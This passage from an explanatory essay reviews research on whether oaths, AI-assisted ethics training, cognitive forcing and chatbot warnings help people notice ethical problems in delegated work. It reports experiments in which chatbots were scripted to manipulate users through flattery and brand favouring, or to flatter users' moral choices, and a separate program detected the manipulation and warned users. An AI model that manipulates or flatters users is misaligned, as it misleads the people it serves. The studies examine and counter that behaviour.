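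After those data became public, Data Colada, a blog that examines behavioural research, published strong evidence that someone had fabricated them. About as many customers had supposedly driven 40,000 miles as 10,000 or 500, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. Round numbers were no more common than any others, although people who write down a mileage often round it. The bloggers couldn't tell from the data who was responsible. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021 (Mazar, 2023).

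Kristal and colleagues compared signing early with signing late, so their results don't show whether a pledge is better than no pledge. In an online tax game with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, 10 of 21 honesty oaths improved compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found a smaller effect than earlier pooled analyses had suggested. By its figures, an oath would reduce the share of people who cheat from, say, 30 per cent to about 25. In one of the paper's studies, an oath made people more dishonest.

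Recalling moral rules has done worse. In a 2008 experiment, students searched grids of numbers for pairs that add up to ten, then reported how many grids they had solved. Those who had first listed ten books claimed 4.22 on average, while those who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed 2.77, close to the scores of students who had no chance to cheat. When Verschuere and colleagues combined results from 19 laboratories and 4,674 participants, those who recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 more grids than the others. The margin of error, from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, rules out a drop close to the original 1.45.

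In *Moral Reminders Do Not Reduce Symptom Over-Reporting Tendencies*, signing a moral contract also did little to stop participants from exaggerating medical symptoms. The researchers suggest that signing may have reassured some people that they were virtuous, which made them feel freer to exaggerate.

These failures are weak evidence against the idea that people overlook ethical problems in delegated work. A student who claims to have solved two more grids than he did already knows his score is false, so recalling the Ten Commandments doesn't reveal a problem he had missed. For the same reason, the oaths that worked probably made lying feel worse rather than easier to notice.

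A general pledge seems unlikely to help the manager either. She could sincerely promise to treat customers fairly without ever connecting that promise to a line of small grey text. She needs a prompt about the pages themselves, like the list of private details that led Zhang's participants to object to a message they had just accepted.

### Training with AI role-players

Training is a more direct attempt to change what people notice. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) put 45 science and engineering undergraduates in South Korea into groups of three. Three AI characters joined each group's online discussion: a social welfare student who worried about people being left out, a philosophy student who stressed duties, and an engineering student who stressed practicality. An AI moderator kept time and summarised the ideas.

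The groups discussed a contact lens that records what its wearer sees, an idea from the television series *Black Mirror*. They listed the people it might affect, wrote imaginary reviews from those people's points of view, picked out the most serious problems and proposed solutions. This took about an hour.

Afterwards, the students scored higher on ethical awareness (Cohen's d = 1.43) and on reasoning about consequences (d = 1.28). Researchers usually call an effect size above 0.8 large.

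However, the students scored themselves. The awareness scale consisted of four statements, including "I recognize that product and AI design often raise ethical issues". Someone who has just spent an hour discussing the ethics of a product will probably agree more strongly with that statement, whether or not they would notice an ethical problem at work the next day. On the reasoning scale, students reported whether they could identify problems and consequences, but they did not have to identify any.

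The study had no control group, and the students answered the questions right after the session. Seo and colleagues acknowledge both limits and cite earlier research in which short-term gains from ethics training did not always last. The experiment therefore can't show whether the AI characters helped, whether any discussion would have worked as well, or whether the students became better at noticing ethical problems.

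The interviews give a better idea of what might have worked. Students credited the stages in which they listed the people affected and wrote reviews for them. One engineering student said they usually went "straight into the problem and solution", and that starting with the people affected felt new. Another had written "everyone indirectly affected" until an AI character suggested a pedestrian in the street. A third kept wondering whether the social welfare student would be satisfied with a solution. A remedy for ethical fading needs to produce changes like these in what people think about.

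The AI characters were less good at disagreeing and accepted almost any point that wasn't plainly wrong. Students rated the other humans in their group higher than the AI characters for contribution, diversity and influence. But they put 59 of their 74 questions to the AI characters, partly because they worried less about seeming confrontational. A course that relies on such characters might make ethical discussion more comfortable but give students less practice raising concerns with colleagues.

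A stronger test would give another group the same hour to list the people the lens affects, without any AI characters. A month later, both groups would review ordinary web pages, and the researchers would count the ethical problems each group mentioned before anyone asked about ethics.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions are features that make people think before they accept a machine's answer. For example, a program might ask users to make their own decision before it shows its suggestion. These features are a remedy for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answers, and could also help people notice ethical problems if they miss them for the same reason.

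*To Trust or to Think* (2021) analysed the choices of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice before seeing them. These three requirements worked about equally well.

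| When the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient to replace | Picked the AI's wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| People with no AI | 49% | Saw no suggestion |
| People who saw the suggestion at once | 8% | 64% |
| People with cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong suggestions. People would still have done much better on those questions without the AI. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. Its value therefore depends on how much worse it is to accept a bad suggestion than to reject a good one.

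People were only modestly less satisfied with the systems that used forcing. They rated them as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5) and were slightly less keen to use them often, though the second difference was not significant. A bigger concern is that forcing seemed to help mainly people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among them, the share who found the best replacement despite a wrong suggestion rose from 2 to 11 per cent, while among the rest it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance.

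A later result is less encouraging. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) tested having people compose their own response before seeing the AI's. This didn't reduce their overall reliance on the AI, and they relied on it more once the extra step was removed, perhaps because they had found the step tiring. The paper recommends forcing people to think only when the AI is not highly confident. That may suit factual errors, but it would do little for the cancellation pages, because an assistant can be highly confident, and correct, that four screens of offers will reduce cancellations.

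*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) comes closer to how people use agents. 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final opinion, some participants had to say what the AI had assumed at one step, and others had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

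People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. But neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed".

Asking users what an assistant assumed might still help them notice ethical problems. If the manager had to say what her assistant had assumed when it moved the cancellation link, she might answer, "that it's fine for customers to give up on cancelling." These three experiments didn't test this, because their tasks and planted errors had nothing to do with ethics.

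Zhang's study of private details in messages comes closest to a test with an ethical outcome. Participants first wrote their own message, a form of cognitive forcing, but the study had no group that skipped this step, so we can't tell whether it helped.

### Assistants that give warnings

An assistant could build the cancellation pages and add, "Some customers who want to leave may not find the way out." Some of the most similar experiments involve warnings about an AI's behaviour rather than the user's.

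In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 Americans plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring particular brands. For some participants, when a separate program detected manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected type and asked a question meant to make them reconsider. In one version they could dismiss the question, and in another they had to write a reply before continuing. Two other groups learned about manipulation beforehand and got no warnings during the chat.

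Participants without any help followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations. Those who saw warnings they could dismiss followed 53.7 per cent, and those who had to write a reply followed 63.0 per cent. The last figure did not differ significantly from either of the others.

The warnings changed participants' behaviour but had no measurable effect on whether they noticed manipulation. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative one, and the warnings made no significant difference to flagging. People who had seen warnings also didn't report more manipulation afterwards. Some may not have bothered to flag a message that already had a warning, but that wouldn't explain why they didn't report more manipulation when asked later.

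Perhaps the barking made people wary of whatever the chatbot had recommended. If ethical warnings worked the same way, a manager might take down the four screens because her assistant had objected, without understanding what was wrong with them. Her customers would be better off, but she would be no more likely to recognise a similar problem next time. So even if a warning improves conduct, researchers can't conclude that the problem was inattention unless they also find that people can explain what they had missed.

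One scripted manipulation did raise an ethical issue about other people. During the work presentation, the chatbot suggested including internal messages and clients' names "to show operational depth". How people respond to a warning at that point would be more relevant to delegation than whether they resist a suggested brand of luggage. But each group had only 30 people, too few to conclude much about a single message.

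Labels on an AI may be less effective than warnings tied to a particular message. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot instructed to treat their conduct as reasonable and morally acceptable. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. A label warning that a chatbot tends to agree with users gives them no information about whether, for example, they owe a sister an apology. The result resembles Leib's finding that advice to lie was just as effective when people knew an AI had written it.

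People may be fairly willing to let an AI check their ethics. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports on 302 people who were asked about using AI either to make moral decisions or to check that others kept to moral standards. Preference for AI averaged 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding. People who considered the checking role more often mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives. But the participants were judging as observers, and might feel differently about a program that questioned their own work.

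### Annoyance, habit and too much trust

The dog's warnings were frequent enough that they could have annoyed people. Based on the error rates that Poonsiriwong and colleagues report, each participant who could dismiss the warnings got about 13 of them in 28 replies, including roughly four false alarms, when the script contained no manipulation. The warnings still worked, but the study lasted only 30 to 40 minutes. A manager who gets that many false alarms every day for a year may respond very differently.

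Research on computer security suggests that a manager would take less notice of an AI assistant's ethical warnings if she saw them often. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite studies in which people paid less attention to a warning the more often they saw it, although changing its appearance slowed the decline. People were also more likely to disregard a warning that interrupted them in the middle of a task than one that came at a quieter moment. The manager might therefore pay more attention if the assistant saved its ethical concerns for the end of a job, provided that she hadn't already moved on.

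Users can also trust warnings too much. Suppose that a manager working alone notices 40 per cent of the ethical problems in her pages. Her new assistant flags 30 per cent, and she acts on every flag. If she stays as alert as before, she also catches 40 per cent of the remaining problems, and the total rises to 58 per cent:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58

But if she assumes that unflagged pages are fine and notices only 10 per cent of the problems the assistant missed, the total is 37 per cent, slightly worse than when she worked alone. These numbers are invented. In both cases, a company that counted only the flags its managers acted on would see a success. To tell the cases apart, it would have to check the pages that the assistant did not flag.

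### Proposals for asking at the right moment

Other designs would have the assistant stop and ask instead of warning the user about finished work. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, borrows the term "zone of indifference" from management theory, where it means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without considering whether they are right. An assistant has a wide zone of indifference if it does anything its safety training doesn't forbid. The paper proposes "dynamic cognitive friction", in which an agent should recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to challenge the user or ask a person to check. It also suggests that people should specify the values in tasks where success is a matter of preference.

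"Reduce subscription cancellations" is a good candidate for such a question. The assistant could ask, "Should members still be able to cancel from the account page?" This gives the manager a real alternative, and the drone experiment suggests that people feel less responsible when they have only one option. If the assistant instead asked, "Shall I streamline the retention flow?", it would be seeking the same permission but hiding what she is deciding. In the experiment by Engelmann and colleagues, wording about the moral side of a choice reduced cheating.

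A stricter assistant would reject vague goals that invite wrongdoing. Tax software, for example, could make users confirm each figure instead of accepting "maximise my refund". The die-roll experiments support this idea, since people who wrote rules were far more honest than those who set a goal. But writing every rule means doing much of the work users wanted to avoid. Some would switch to a less demanding assistant, as people in a smaller experiment by Köbis and colleagues preferred agents that had already cheated.

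Explicit instructions also do more to prevent plausible deniability than to help people notice ethical problems they have missed. A developer who has never thought about how long to keep customers' data won't include a rule about it. The agent would have to raise the question, for example by listing the choices that affect other people and leaving them blank for her to fill in.

All these designs add work, so an obvious compromise is to use them only when the stakes are high. The DeepMind researchers propose stricter controls for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, than for those that can, such as drafting one. This rule would be fairly easy to program, but whether an action can be undone is a poor guide to its ethical stakes. The company could restore the old cancellation link in a minute, but a customer might not get back the six months of payments she had tried to stop.

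A company could instead list in advance the kinds of change that need a person's decision, such as anything that affects cancelling, the storage of personal data or access for disabled customers. Someone would still have to recognise those issues, but could do it once, calmly and without a target to meet. If Rees and colleagues are right about the "should self", people are most likely to think about their values under those conditions. The list would miss problems that nobody had foreseen.

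It would also have to be short, because approvals easily become routine. In Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews, one regular user of AI described checking its work at first, then thinking, "Okay, I can offload this." Another said that a long exchange with an agent could consist of little more than "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". A third watched YouTube while a coding agent worked. A fourth started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. The cancellation pages would show no such failure to prompt checking, since everything on them works.

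If the manager approved a hundred changes a day at 20 seconds each, she would spend 33 minutes and barely have time to open the pages for each one. If she reviewed only five, at five minutes each, she would spend 25 minutes and have time to try cancelling a subscription herself. The other 95 changes would go live without her seeing them, so someone else at the company should regularly check a random sample of those.
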